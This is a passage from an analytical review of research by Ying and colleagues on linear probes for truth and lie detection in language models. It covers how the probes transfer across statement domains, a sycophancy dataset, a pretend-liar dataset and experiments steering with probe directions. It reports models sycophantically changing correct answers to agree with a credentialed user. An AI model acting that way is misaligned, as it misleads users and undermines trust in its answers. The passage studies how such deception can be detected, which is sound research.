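| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | a verdict on an action, such as telling a jury the correct information |

Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. From definitional to empirical statements, for example, the AUROC was 0.99.

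Negation and plausibility may account for some of this. For every kind of statement except ethical ones, a language model made the false statements from true ones by adding "not" or changing a name or number. "Not" therefore occurs mainly in false statements, and strong associations mainly in true ones. The ethical data are a better test because the reply is either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and the action determines which is correct. Transfer to and from these data suggests that the probes had learned more than polarity.

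Two other datasets contained unusual kinds of lies. For sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues collected science questions where the model changed its answer after a user with expert credentials gave a different one. They compared these with cases where the user gave the model's original answer. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so the researchers labelled false statements as honest and true ones as lies.

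Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these lies. Probes trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. But a single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, even though probes trained on narrow data don't find it.

This conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The joint probe was trained on both kinds of lie, and a pooled probe can succeed on its training domains even if they share no truth direction. With $a=0$, $b=8$ and seven domains, the simple model gives an AUROC of 0.98 on every domain, although no probe trained on one domain would transfer to another.

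It is also doubtful that the joint direction represents truth, because it has to accept true statements in most of the data but false ones from the pretend liar. A direction that tracked compliance with the prompt would accept both, and compliance also fit the results of many of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested. But compliance wouldn't identify the sycophantic answers, because the model agrees with the user in both halves of the sycophancy dataset.

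The sycophantic answers may not all be lies, either. An unsure model could reasonably revise its judgment when a professor disagrees, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct deferred more often when it had been less confident. If the model represents the professor's answer as correct, a truth probe should accept that answer. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, but disagreement can also change what a model represents as correct on such questions.

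Probes transferred better between factual statements and sycophantic answers in base models than in chat models. Probes trained on the four kinds other than ethical reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The Qwen models showed the difference only with stronger regularization. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change behind the weaker transfer might help to explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The weaker transfer could equally reflect a greater tendency to accept what the user says as true, and the comparison doesn't test whether either change causes sycophancy.

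Researchers looked for directions of different generality by removing information from the activations and training new probes on what was left. After they removed everything that let a linear probe recognize one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data. Some of these probes transferred to certain domains but failed on others. This pattern favors partly overlapping directions, because if the model had only one truth direction, removing it would have eliminated the signal in every domain.

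In another experiment, they repeatedly trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained again. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each was accurate across domains. This could happen without the model having five general features, because logistic regression rarely finds the exact direction of the difference between true and false activations. Removing the direction it finds therefore leaves part of the difference, which the next probe can use.

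After also removing directions that several domains share, they found others that worked in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere. These are the clearest evidence that some truth directions are domain-specific, although a direction that works in only one dataset could also reflect how that dataset was written.

Ying and colleagues added such directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered factual questions. The domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. One explanation they offer is that the model uses the specific directions, and the general direction is only a combination of them. That would be evidence for many overlapping directions rather than a single hidden one. But the ratio of the two probabilities changed by only about 5% and 7%.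 The general direction also included variation from the sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, so the mix of training data may explain the result just as well.
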